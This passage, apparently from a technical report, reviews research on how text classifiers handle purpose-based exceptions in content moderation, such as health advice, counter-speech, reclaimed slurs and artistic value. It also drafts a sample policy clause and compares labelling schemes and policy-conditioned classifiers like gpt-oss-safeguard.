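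A designer who noticed this could ignore the form and get back to 90 errors. If senders can also rewrite their texts, for instance by surrounding erotica with health advice, even 90 errors isn't guaranteed.

Research on strategic classification studies this kind of behaviour. In the standard model, people change the features a classifier sees, but the true label stays the same (*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, 2024). *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) observes that this harms the classifier only when the item should have been refused. In the example, if the publishers of the 5 exempt descriptions also lied, the classifier would still reach the right result for them. Keeping the rule secret is not a complete defence, because people will still try to improve their chances (*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*,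 2025). A publisher's identity is therefore much more useful when the system can verify it.

### Errors that a better model or a longer excerpt would remove

Suppose a real classifier makes 130 errors on the 1,000 passages. A better model could remove 40 of them, but not the other 90, which are the irreducible error for those inputs. An error is the model's fault if a careful reader, given only the same text, can reliably classify the passage correctly.

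The irreducible error is the minimum for a given input, so showing the classifier more text can lower it. If 25 of the 40 non-exempt bare descriptions come from erotic stories, a few more paragraphs might move them into the clearly erotic group. The minimum would then fall from 90 to 65 without any information about the publisher. A longer excerpt works like truthful context in the proof, so it can't raise the minimum. But if a clinic and a pornographic site both publish the same leaflet in full, a longer excerpt wouldn't help the classifier tell the two uses apart.

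Annotators' mistakes can look like irreducible error. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) reports that in one widely used collection of tweets, some retweets have different labels although the text is the same. The labels could differ because the people who shared the tweet had different purposes. But if the annotators saw only the text, they were inconsistent, and clearer instructions or more annotators per item might fix the problem.

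### Measuring the limit with people

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real traffic, but two groups of people can estimate the limit. One group labels a random sample from the text alone, and the other labels the same items with the context that the rule makes relevant. If the second group's labels are correct, the share of items that the two groups label differently is the first group's error rate. In the invented example, readers who always made the best guess from the text would mislabel 90 of the 1,000 items.

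The estimate will be too high if the text-only readers guess badly, and usually also if the labelling is inconsistent. It will be too low if the context leaves out the deciding fact. A third group that labels the text alone again would show how many labels change with no new information. This check is useful even when software does the labelling. When Yue ran Claude Haiku a second time on about 60,000 comments, 2.4% of its flags changed.

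A simpler method uses soft labels, which are probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) shows that exact soft labels give an unbiased estimate of the Bayes error without any classifier. Each item has a probability of being exempt and a probability of not being exempt, and the estimate is the average of the smaller one across all items. A bare description with a 60% chance of being exempt contributes 0.4 to that average.

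Annotators' votes can be a poor substitute for the probabilities. *Practical estimation* gives an example in which an estimated Bayes error was higher than the error rate of an existing image classifier, which is impossible if both figures are right. Votes can also make the limit look too low. If ten readers all assume that a bare description comes from a clinic, the estimated uncertainty is zero, even if 40% of the copies come from elsewhere.

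### Labels with and without the conversation

Most studies that compare labels with and without context concern abusive comments, and the context is usually the preceding conversation. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the comment before it and the discussion's title. With context, the label changed for 13 comments (5.2%), nine to toxic and four to non-toxic. With so few changes, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%.

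*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) used a much larger sample of 10,000 news comments. Earlier annotators had labelled each comment on its own, and five new ones labelled it after also seeing the previous comment. The yes-or-no label changed for 5.3% of comments. The share of annotators who called a comment toxic changed for 33.9%, usually downward. Some of that change probably had nothing to do with context, since the annotators and the number of them per comment also differed.

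Yue's newer analysis of nearly all of these comments shows that a figure like 5.3% can be a small share of all comments but a large majority of the flagged ones. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its annotators said so. By that measure, the original annotators labelled 7.2% of the comments toxic, but new annotators who saw the previous comment labelled only 1.2% toxic. At least 6% of the labels therefore changed, and at least five in six of the comments originally labelled toxic lost that label. The new annotators may also have been more lenient, so context may not explain the whole drop.

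Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, reduced that problem by using the same pool of crowd workers for both rounds, about three months apart. The workers labelled 8,018 tweets with and without all the earlier tweets in the thread. The share labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10% with context, so at least 8% of the labels changed. Without the thread, the workers relied heavily on vocabulary. The correlation between profanity and an abusive label was 0.77 for isolated tweets but only 0.39 with context. Tweets with longer threads were less likely to be labelled abusive, but this was true even when they were shown in isolation, and context lowered the rate by about eight points whatever the length of the thread.

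The most careful design is in *Quantifying the impact of context* (2022), by Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, who criticised the Wikipedia study for its size and both toxicity studies for using different annotators in each round. Ten trained students labelled 10,759 YouTube comments with and without the conversation as context, and none of them saw the same comment twice. Median agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.617 with context and 0.582 without. The gain was modest and left plenty of disagreement unresolved. Without context, annotators were more likely to miss hate speech, especially comments that incited violence.

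Context therefore made comments look worse on Wikipedia and YouTube but better on Twitter and the news sites. *Graphically Speaking* (2025), which reviews some of this work, also notes this contrast. A designer can't assume that text-only labels always lead to over-blocking.

### Rare categories and ordinary traffic

The closest equivalent to a purpose exception in these studies is counter-speech, which challenges or condemns another person's abuse, sometimes in abusive terms. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, collected 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments by searching for hate words. Separate groups of annotators labelled the second comment in each pair as hate, counter-speech or neutral, either with or without seeing the first.

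Of the comments that annotators labelled counter-speech when they saw the context, only 26% got the same label without it, while 55% were labelled neutral and 19% hate. Of the neutral comments, 82% kept their label. (The paper's text describes these percentages in the opposite direction, but they add up to 100 only in this one.) Weighted by how common each label was, the figures imply that about 38% of all labels changed. This is far above the 5% in the random samples, which seems to be largely because the search for hate words produced so many difficult cases.

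Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing CAD*, recorded whether trained annotators needed earlier posts to label each of about 25,000 Reddit entries. Counter-speech made up 0.8% of the labels, and all of it needed earlier posts, because the definition requires some abuse to respond to. Between 25% and 32% of the labels for each of the three kinds of abuse also needed them. Together, these cases make up only about 6% of all labels, which is close to the figure for the random samples even though it includes a category that depended entirely on context.

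Suppose health advice makes up 1% of a platform's posts, and context would change the label of half of them. That adds only half a percentage point to the overall share of changed labels. An overall share of 5% can therefore show that most ordinary posts don't need that context, but context could still change every label in a category that makes up less than 5% of the traffic. Xenos and colleagues found a similar effect when they used a model to pick out 250 comments likely to depend on context. By their measure, 39.6% of those comments did, compared with 17.2% of 250 random ones.

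Most of these studies also supplied context, such as the previous comment, that rarely decides whether a purpose exception applies. The previous comment may show that a remark was a joke, but it usually won't show that a clinic wrote a leaflet or that only researchers can open an archive. CASE-Bench, a safety benchmark for chatbots, supplies more of the surrounding situation.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from communities that have reclaimed certain slurs to judge 300 posts containing those words. For each post, the annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report it if the author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author didn't. For two of the three words, they were generally less willing to report the same text if the author belonged to the group.

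When the annotators imagined a Black author, their answers for the n-word differed from the scores of Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, by an average of 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.14 when they imagined an author who wasn't Black. The sample was small, and asking annotators to imagine both kinds of author for every post may have encouraged them to give different answers. They also disagreed with one another a great deal, so knowing the author would not have produced a single correct label for every post.

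To estimate the limit for sexual health advice, a platform would need a sample rich in passages like the condom instructions, drawn from clinics, schools, forums and fiction. Its annotators would need to see the publisher, the whole page and the likely audience. The platform should then report the share of labels that changed separately for exempt material, and reweight the sample to match normal traffic before giving an overall figure.

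## How well classifiers tell discussion from promotion

In practice, a text-only classifier can make far more errors than the unavoidable minimum, because it may misclassify text whose wording does show its purpose. A leaflet tells the reader what to do and in what order, an advertisement praises a product and gives a price, and someone who quotes a slur to condemn it usually adds some sign of disapproval. Classifiers detect these signs fairly well when discussion and promotion differ in form, but much less well when they share a topic and vocabulary.

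### Purpose as a kind of genre

The best evidence that words reveal purpose comes from genre identification, which sorts texts into types such as news, instructions and advertising. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, point out that the task depends partly on the author's purpose. An earlier genre study, *ChatGPT* (2023), defines an informational text as one that mainly aims to inform, an instructional text as one that teaches the reader to do something, such as a recipe, and a promotional text as one that tries to sell something and often addresses the reader directly.

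Early classifiers were poor at telling discussion from promotion. *Recognizing Text Genres with Simple Metrics Using Discriminant Analysis*, from 1994, reports errors on 170 of 374 non-fiction texts in nine categories. The error rate was 25% for news reports but 67% for popular lore, and the method tended to confuse hobby guides with scholarly writing.

Modern models do better. *LLMs Know More Than Words* (2025) uses F1 scores to measure how well classifiers tell poetry, novels and drama apart, two genres at a time. An F1 score combines the share of a genre's texts that a classifier finds with the share of its guesses that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Two versions of the RoBERTa language model scored from 0.69 to 0.85, averaged across languages.

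Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues tested how well models identify the genre of web pages. They compared a small classifier, trained on 1,772 labelled texts, with nine large language models that received only a description of the eight genres. The test set had 272 English pages and 80 pages in each of three South Slavic languages. The small classifier beat most of the large models, so a model can learn to recognise genre from relatively few examples. Its lead was clearest in the South Slavic languages, but the researchers had removed many of the harder pages from those sets. The small classifier is also much faster: on a related task, GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds per text and the equivalent small classifier took 0.02.

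People don't agree perfectly on genre either. In earlier projects, the expert annotators reached an agreement of 0.71, just above the 0.667 that researchers often treat as the minimum for reliable labels.

Genre would help with the condom passage if the classifier had the whole document, because a leaflet is instruction and a story is literary prose. But genre labels don't match most purpose exceptions. A guide to using condoms and a guide to hiding an eating disorder are both instruction. In the 2023 definitions, "promotion" mainly means selling, while promoting an ideology counts as opinion, along with reviews and editorials. A genre classifier can therefore recognise that a text gives instructions, but not whether the rule should protect them.

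Detecting a writer's stance comes closer to what a purpose-based exception requires. The system in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes comments with adjectives such as "polite", "fact-based" and "devaluing", and uses them to separate hate speech from counter-speech. Those adjectives could apply to a comment on any topic, so they give information about the writer's attitude that a list of forbidden words would miss.

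### Use and mention

A writer's attitude matters most when they repeat someone else's words. Philosophers distinguish between using words to assert or promote something and mentioning them to quote or discuss them. A person who writes that vaccines alter DNA is using the claim, while a nurse who writes that the claim is false is mentioning it, even though the two texts share most of their vocabulary.

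Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this distinction in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* with 1,826 pairs of texts, each made up of a hateful or false statement and a reply that challenged it. The replies echoed the statements, and the longest run of words shared by a pair averaged 3.4 words. The researchers asked models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language and, separately, whether it was hate speech or misinformation.

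GPT-4, then the strongest model they tried, gave these results:

| GPT-4's errors | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Replies where it took mention for use | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Statements where it took use for mention | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Replies it wrongly flagged as harmful | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| Harmful statements it missed | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| Replies it wrongly flagged, with the fullest prompt | 1.6% | 4.2% |
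| Harmful statements it missed, with the fullest prompt | 22.4% | 10.4% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo mistook mention for use much less often, in 7% of replies to hate speech and 8% of replies to misinformation. But it also mistook half of the misinformation statements for mentions, so its lower error rate mostly reflects a greater willingness to answer "mention". A low false-positive rate on counter-speech therefore means little unless we also know how much real abuse the model misses.

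This confusion seems to lead to moderation errors. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies where it had missed the distinction, but only 4.5% of the others. Some replies may be difficult enough to cause both errors, so this comparison doesn't prove that one led to the other. The effect of changing the prompt is better evidence.

The fullest prompt defined use and mention, stated that mentioning harmful language doesn't make a text harmful, gave worked examples, and had GPT-4 reason step by step. It reduced wrong flags by 83% for hate speech and 59% for misinformation, but GPT-4 missed about 2.4 percentage points more of the harmful statements in each category. The definitions and the statement about mentioning harmful language had a smaller effect on their own, reducing wrong flags from 8.9% to 5.4% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 7.3% for misinformation.

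GPT-4 saw the same texts under both prompts, so the errors that disappeared were avoidable, though some of the remaining ones may not be. Gligorić and colleagues didn't measure how well people would label those texts, so we can't tell from their results how close GPT-4 came to the best accuracy possible from the text alone.

GPT-4 did better when a reply attacked the misinformation strongly, with words such as "fake", "lying" and "misleading". The words "please" and "correct", along with medical terms such as "mRNA" and "vaccine", were more common in the replies it wrongly flagged. This matters to anyone who publishes health information, because a clinic correcting a myth would normally write in that polite, technical way. The rate of wrong flags also varied with the group targeted by the original abuse. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of replies to antisemitic statements but under 1% of replies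 to statements about migrants.

Quotation marks didn't help, although they are the standard sign of mention. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of misinformation replies that contained them and 9.8% of those that didn't. Gligorić and colleagues suggest the reason is that people tend to quote the most severe language word for word. The gap for hate speech looks even larger, at 28.6% against 7.2%, but those percentages appear to come from only 2 of 7 replies and 6 of 83.

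### Newer models and rules about intent

GPT-4 is now an old model. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models on a broader version of the problem. They wrote three separate rules and asked each model to apply one rule at a time:

- The appearance rule covers offensive wording, but not mild, joking or quoted words unless they are severe, repeated or dominant.
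- The intention rule covers an author's harmful aims, and excludes quotation, criticism, reporting and neutral discussion.
- The demonstration rule covers usable methods, steps or details that somebody could imitate.

The intention rule is effectively a purpose exception. To produce the correct labels for four existing datasets, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, score each text from 0 to 10 on six features, including the author's approval of the act described and the neutrality of the author's stance. A fixed formula then turned the scores into labels. For example, a text broke the intention rule only if it had a harmful theme and its approval score was more than two points higher than its neutrality score.

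GPT-5.2's errors varied with the kind of text, so they didn't all match GPT-4's. On a large set of online comments, it classified 91% correctly under the intention rule but found only 33% of the violations. Overall accuracy was high because few comments broke the rule. On conversations between people and chatbots, it found 73% of the violations but was right only 69% of the time, mostly because it flagged too much. A developer who tested the prompt on one kind of text could therefore expect the wrong kind of error on another.

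Under the appearance rule, the models still over-blocked comments because of quoted or joking words, even though the rule exempted most such words. GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the comments that broke the rule but classified only 63% of all comments correctly, so most of its errors were false positives.

The researchers also looked at texts for which two rules required different answers. A comment full of swear words but with no hostile aim, for instance, might break the appearance rule and not the intention rule. GPT-5.2 got both answers right for 74% of such texts among the online comments but only 41% in the moderation dataset that Markov and colleagues released.

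GPT-5.2 did worse at separating intention from demonstration. When the rules for intention and demonstration required different answers, it got both right for between 17% and 53% of the texts, depending on the dataset. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to kill a person and get away with it. The question suggests a harmful aim but gives no method, yet the open model Llama 3.1 flagged it under both rules. The reverse confusion would matter more for health information. A recovery story can contain details that somebody could copy even though its author wants to discourage the behaviour, so a rule may need to treat the details and the author's intention separately.

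These figures depend on labels produced by a formula. To check the labels, five people with research backgrounds in language processing labelled 200 of the texts. For the intention rule, their majority view matched the formula on 84% of texts, but pairs of annotators agreed only 71% of the time. The sample overrepresented difficult cases and annotators could answer "uncertain", which probably lowered agreement. Still, no model can match every reader on intent when readers disagree this often. Models newer than GPT-5.2 may follow the rules better, but readers would still disagree about intent.

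### Recovery, harm reduction and reclaimed slurs

Material about eating disorders is especially difficult to classify because the permitted and restricted versions can describe the same behaviour. *Tied In on TikTok* (2026) uses three categories: content that encourages people to develop or keep an eating disorder, content that shares experiences to raise awareness, and content about recovery. It lists counting calories and posts about what the creator eats in a day as encouragement, and "eating in recovery" as recovery content. Two similar lists of meals could therefore belong in different categories, and a classifier couldn't tell which from the list alone, though an added sentence about getting better might be enough.

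*A Novel Site-Agnostic Multimodal Deep Learning Model to Identify Pro-Eating Disorder Content* (2023) applied a classifier to 447 posts from recovery forums on Reddit. The classifier used both text and images, so it had more information than a text-only classifier would. It labelled 301 posts as favouring recovery, 18 as neutral and 128, or 29%, as promoting eating disorders. Earlier studies had found that recovery forums also contain a good deal of harmful material, so some of the 128 labels may be correct and the 29% is not a false-positive rate. Someone would have to read those posts to learn how many were mislabelled.

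Most of the available measurements for suicide concern severity. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and a psychiatrist rated each on a four-level scale from warning signs to an attempt. Commercial moderation services separated high-risk posts from the rest well, with an F1 score of 0.86, but their average F1 across the four levels was 0.395 because they put too many posts in the most severe category.

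A post can fall at the most severe level and still have a protective purpose, such as one that describes a past suicide attempt in order to persuade others to seek help. A classifier that mainly tracks severity would probably rate that post as more dangerous than a vague message encouraging a stranger to give up. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024) has a moderator review the model's classification before choosing what to do, which seems sensible for this reason.

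A classifier can use context without identifying a text's purpose. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (2025) presents a system that reads a whole sentence to decide whether a word refers to a drug or has its ordinary meaning. This should prevent many false positives, since drug slang terms often have innocent uses. But knowing that a word refers to a drug wouldn't separate a dealer's advertisement from a charity's advice on avoiding an overdose, because both refer to the drug.

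*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) provides a more direct test, using slurs. It compared four general language models with four moderation systems by reusing the 300 posts from *IYKYK*, in which members of the affected communities had judged whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory. The posts also include quotations, counter-speech and discussions of the words themselves.

The systems' agreement with the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right for 59% of the posts. Only two systems did better, and both needed a prompt with detailed definitions. WildGuard, a guard model, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, although its developers built it to check chatbot conversations, not isolated posts.

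The annotators had been asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but the posts often don't show whether that is true. Some of the disagreement in these results may therefore come from missing facts, which a better text-only classifier couldn't supply, rather than from poor interpretation of the text.

Adding definitions to the prompt improved the F1 scores of GPT-4o and three other systems but lowered those of two more. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, a guard model that reads a written policy, that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute the gain to the model giving posts lower scores in general, not to it better separating reclaimed posts from derogatory ones. But the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the new wording may have helped the model separate them a little. It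 also made the model more likely to miss real abuse.

The definitions affected the models' explanations more consistently. The explanations repeated the prompt's vocabulary whichever label the model had chosen, so an explanation that cites the exception is not evidence that the model applied it properly.

### Artistic value

Exceptions for art raise a different problem, because artists often include restricted material on purpose. A crime drama may need a convincing threat, and a classifier can correctly detect the threat without accounting for its role in the story.

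Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, ran the scripts of 81 popular American television episodes through OpenAI's moderation service. The service flagged 69% of them, including half of those rated TV-PG, which warns that a programme may be unsuitable for younger children, and 71% of those rated TV-14. OpenAI's minimum age for users was 13. Violence was the most common reason for a flag. By comparing many scores and flags, the researchers worked out that the service's thresholds were about 0.62 for violence and 0.53 for sexual content.

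They also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from summaries of the same shows. The service flagged 19% and 17% of these, far fewer than the real scripts. The models' training to avoid explicit material may explain some of this difference. But length could explain much of it, since a long text has more chances to trigger a flag. Real scripts averaged about 11,700 words, while generated scripts averaged 576 words in a trial of the chosen prompt.

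OpenAI's violence category covered depictions of violence and had no exception for drama, so many of the flags were probably correct under OpenAI's rule, and 69% shouldn't be read as a false-positive rate. The audit shows what happens when a platform applies a general safety rule to television, but not whether the classifier could recognise artistic value if the rule required it. It also tested an older version of the service, which had eleven categories instead of the present thirteen.

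Artistic images cause similar trouble. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 50 posts that the social network Bluesky had given a warning label but annotators considered safe. The posts included film stills labelled as graphic, album covers labelled as sexual, and body art that resembled self-harm. Others were replies that the annotators had read without the rest of the conversation, so Bluesky's labels on those may have been right.

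The Mason City school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to help choose which library books to remove. A 2023 state law required school library books to be "age appropriate" and free of "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act", according to The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper. The district had about three months to comply. Administrators listed commonly challenged books and took out of the list those that people had challenged for reasons other than sex, according to Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023). For each remaining title in the district's libraries, they asked ChatGPT whether the book described or depicted a sex act, and they removed the book if the answer was yes.

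Pendharkar (2023), in *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban*, reports that the list had about 50 titles and the district removed 19 books, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Alice Walker's *The Color Purple* and Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent responsible, told Popular Science that she had read many of the books herself and that the final list didn't surprise the district's teacher librarian.

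ChatGPT received only the titles and had to rely on what it had learned about each book in training, so it was not acting as a text-only classifier. When Popular Science asked which of the 19 books contained "explicit or sexual scenes", ChatGPT identified only four. The two sets of answers don't necessarily conflict, because the wording was different and a book can describe a sex act without being explicit. ChatGPT's answers about *The Kite Runner* did contradict each other. The first described the book as having little or no explicit sexual content, but a later one noted that it describes a sexual assault.

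Exman called the age requirement "pretty subjective" and used ChatGPT for the part of the law that seemed more objective. The question to ChatGPT therefore left out literary value, so even perfect answers could have removed *Beloved*. Calli Schroeder and Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, criticised the district in August 2023. In *AI Harm Report*, they argued that assessing context and artistic merit requires personal judgment, which an algorithm can't accurately replace.

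Their objection is stronger for judging a text's merit than for identifying its form. A classifier can often tell from the words that a text is a novel or a screenplay, and that may be enough for a rule that exempts fiction. It isn't enough for *Miller*, because pornography can also take the form of a novel. Qualities that critics look for, such as characterisation and style, are in the text too, but readers who notice the same qualities can still disagree about their worth.

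Neither the television audit nor the Iowa case measured how often readers agree about merit. Trained annotators disagreed fairly often about genre and intent, even with written definitions. Merit has no definition as precise as those, so agreement on it would probably be lower. If seven readers in ten thought a novel had serious value, even the best classifier would disagree with the other three.

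A model could still learn to predict what a particular panel would decide, which might be useful to a classification board with a long record of decisions. It would be hard to tell whether the predictions depended on the writing or on the book's reputation. *Beloved* has decades of reviews and a Pulitzer Prize, and a language model's training data probably covers both. An unknown writer's first novel has neither, so a fair test of whether a model can recognise merit would have to use unpublished work.

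## Writing the exception into a classifier

Anyone who writes an exception for "educational purposes" into a classifier has to replace that phrase with features a reader can check in the text. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which introduces a set of ready-made policies, says that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to overly broad filtering.

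### From a purpose to checkable features

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts for a policy that a model will read: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and a few short examples of borderline cases on both sides. It also advises policy writers to avoid words such as "generally", state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person.

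The invented clause below follows most of that advice. It is for a site that restricts sexually explicit text but allows health advice.

An example policy restricts text that describes a sexual act or an aroused body, unless a health exception applies. To qualify for the exception, the text must (1) give instructions or facts about contraception, infection, pregnancy, sexual pain or another health matter, (2) use every explicit detail as part of a step, fact, reason or warning about that matter, and (3) address the reader or discuss people in general, without narrating a sexual encounter. The exception never covers an offer of sex or text that sexualises a child. A label such as "for education only" does not count in the text's favour, and slang, jokes, spelling mistakes and an encouraging tone do not count against it. If the text starts or stops mid-sentence and the missing words could change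 the answer, the classifier should answer "review". Under this policy, the classifier should allow "Get your partner to roll it on for you. It's hot, and nobody forgets. If it won't unroll, it's inside out, so bin it and grab a new one." It should restrict "He pinched the tip, as the packet said to, and rolled it down slowly while his wife watched, breathing hard."

The condom passage meets all three conditions. It is about contraception and infection, its explicit words are part of instructions on when to do something, and it doesn't describe an encounter between particular people.

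Example A is borderline because of "It's hot". The clause allows the example because the phrase gives a reason to use a condom, and an encouraging tone doesn't count against the text. Example B fails the second and third conditions because the wife's breathing has nothing to do with using a condom correctly, and the sentence narrates an encounter. A model that looked only for health information might still allow Example B because it contains an accurate instruction.

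If the classifier sees only the two sentences of the condom passage, without the rest of the erotic story, the clause still allows them. This is part of the error that no wording can remove. If the classifier saw the whole story, the third condition would fail.

The clause is also narrower than the phrase it replaces. It doesn't protect a sex scene that a literature teacher assigns to a class, or a patient's account of painful first-time sex. The site could add a condition for personal accounts, perhaps one that allows explicit detail only about symptoms. Reviewers will still disagree sometimes, for example over whether a detail belongs to a step, but they can argue about particular words instead of guessing at the writer's motives.

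OpenAI's early testing suggests that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. The sample clause is short enough to leave room for definitions and a few more examples.

### Choosing the labels

The sample clause produces three answers: allow, restrict and review. These are enough to run a filter, but they don't record why the classifier allowed a text. The condom leaflet and a football report both get "allow". If a school later wants to hide health advice from its youngest pupils, somebody will have to search the allowed texts for it. The school also can't calculate the false-positive rate for health advice until somebody marks which texts contain it.

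Two labels avoid this. One could record whether the text is sexually explicit, and the other whether it is health instruction. The condom passage gets both, Example B gets only the first, and the football report gets neither. Each site can then decide how to handle each combination. A children's service could block flirting but keep condom advice, which Hive's Level 1 doesn't allow because it groups the two together. The main drawback is that annotators have to make a second, often harder, judgment about every text.

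OpenAI's guide includes a spam policy with a similar design. One label records whether the text contains spam, and the other records whether the user is asking for spam. A request to write "a sales blast message with 10 links" gets the lowest level on the first label and a higher level on the second.

A severity scale is another option. Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *BingoGuard*, sort chatbot replies on eleven topics into a safe level and four levels of increasing harm. Seven features determine the level, including whether a reply is educational or malicious, whether it discusses, instructs or endorses, and how graphic it is. These are some of the rubric's examples for sexual content:

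| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | Educational resources on sexual wellness; romance that isn't explicit |
| 2 | General, non-graphic instructions on sexual activity; personal accounts of sexual problems |
| 3 | Condom advertisements; detailed "soft core" instructions or descriptions of sexual acts |
| 4 | Detailed "hard core" instructions; promotion of illegal sex work |

The condom passage could fit any of the first three levels because it is an educational resource, it gives instructions on sexual activity, and the instructions are fairly detailed. Under the rubric, annotators should choose the lowest plausible level when a reply's meaning depends on context, which points to level 1. A designer could use the same rule in any labelling scheme to resolve doubt in favour of exempt material.

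A scale lets each platform choose its own cut-off without relabelling anything. But the scale combines purpose and explicitness in one number. A platform that blocks level 1 to remove romance also removes sex education, and one that blocks level 3 might also remove a clinic's notice about free condoms if the classifier labels it an advertisement.

To create examples at each level, Yin and colleagues had language models rewrite harmful replies to be more or less severe, and people selected the rewrites that fitted the rubric. The researchers then trained a separate text generator for each level and used the generators' output to train BingoGuard, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. On 988 test replies, BingoGuard averaged an F1 score of 0.78 for severity, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o with five examples in its prompt.

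BingoGuard also gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a reply is unsafe. Yin and colleagues left level 1 replies out of the training for that answer because including them hurt results on other benchmarks. This may be because other policies treat such replies as safe. Even so, BingoGuard marked 19% of the level 1 test replies as unsafe, which would be false positives for a platform that permits level 1. Those replies answered harmful requests on all eleven topics, so the rate for clinic leaflets could be quite different.

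A classifier's confidence in a yes-or-no answer is a poor substitute for a severity label. BingoGuard's average confidence on unsafe replies was above 0.9 at every severity level. The test set had several replies to the same request in 279 cases, and in 80 of these, BingoGuard's confidence scores ranked the replies differently from their severity levels. A platform that raised the threshold to allow mild material could therefore let through some of the severe material instead.

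Two labels are usually better for a purpose exception, because they keep the health advice identifiable when the rule changes. The explicitness label can still be a scale.

### Training on labels or reading the policy

A conventional classifier learns the rule from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier never sees the policy. It has to infer the policy from what the restricted examples have in common and how they differ from the permitted ones. If every permitted leaflet in the training data came from one clinic, the classifier might learn that clinic's style instead of the three conditions. Changing the clause also means relabelling the affected examples and retraining.

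A policy-conditioned classifier reads the clause each time it judges a text. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes that anyone can download. The developer puts the policy in one part of the input and the text in another. The model writes out its reasoning, then answers in the format the policy specifies, such as a 0 or 1, a category, or a verdict with a short explanation. OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of experts. Because the policy is part of the input, a developer can edit the third condition of the sample clause and rerun the same test texts that day.

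OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the right label under every policy.

| Model | All labels correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
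| GPT-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before the extra training) | 32.5% |

These scores understate how accurately the models apply individual policies. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 48% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used or the accuracy on each, so we can't tell from the table how often the model would apply a single clause correctly. The extra training did help, since the larger model scored almost 14 points higher with it than without it.

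gpt-oss-safeguard did not consistently outperform GPT-5-thinking. On the moderation dataset from Markov and colleagues, both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot, GPT-5-thinking scored 0.01 or 0.02 higher.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. A large platform with a stable rule and plenty of labelled health advice may therefore prefer the conventional method, while a small forum with a clear clause but few examples would probably do better with a policy-conditioned classifier. A platform can also use both. Because gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run, OpenAI suggests using small classifiers to select which texts to send to it.

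That arrangement suits a purpose exception because the small classifier only has to recognise that a text is about sex, and the larger model can then apply the exception. The exception would stop working if somebody let the small classifier block high-scoring texts directly to save money, because a condom leaflet may score very high for sexual content.

OpenAI also reports that adding policies to the prompt causes small but meaningful losses in accuracy. A developer should therefore test the health clause alongside the other policies that will be in the prompt. Asking the model for an explanation can help locate a condition that it misread, but the explanation doesn't prove that the model applied the condition, as Chance and Chang's work on reclaimed slurs showed.

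### Policy-conditioned classifiers released in 2026

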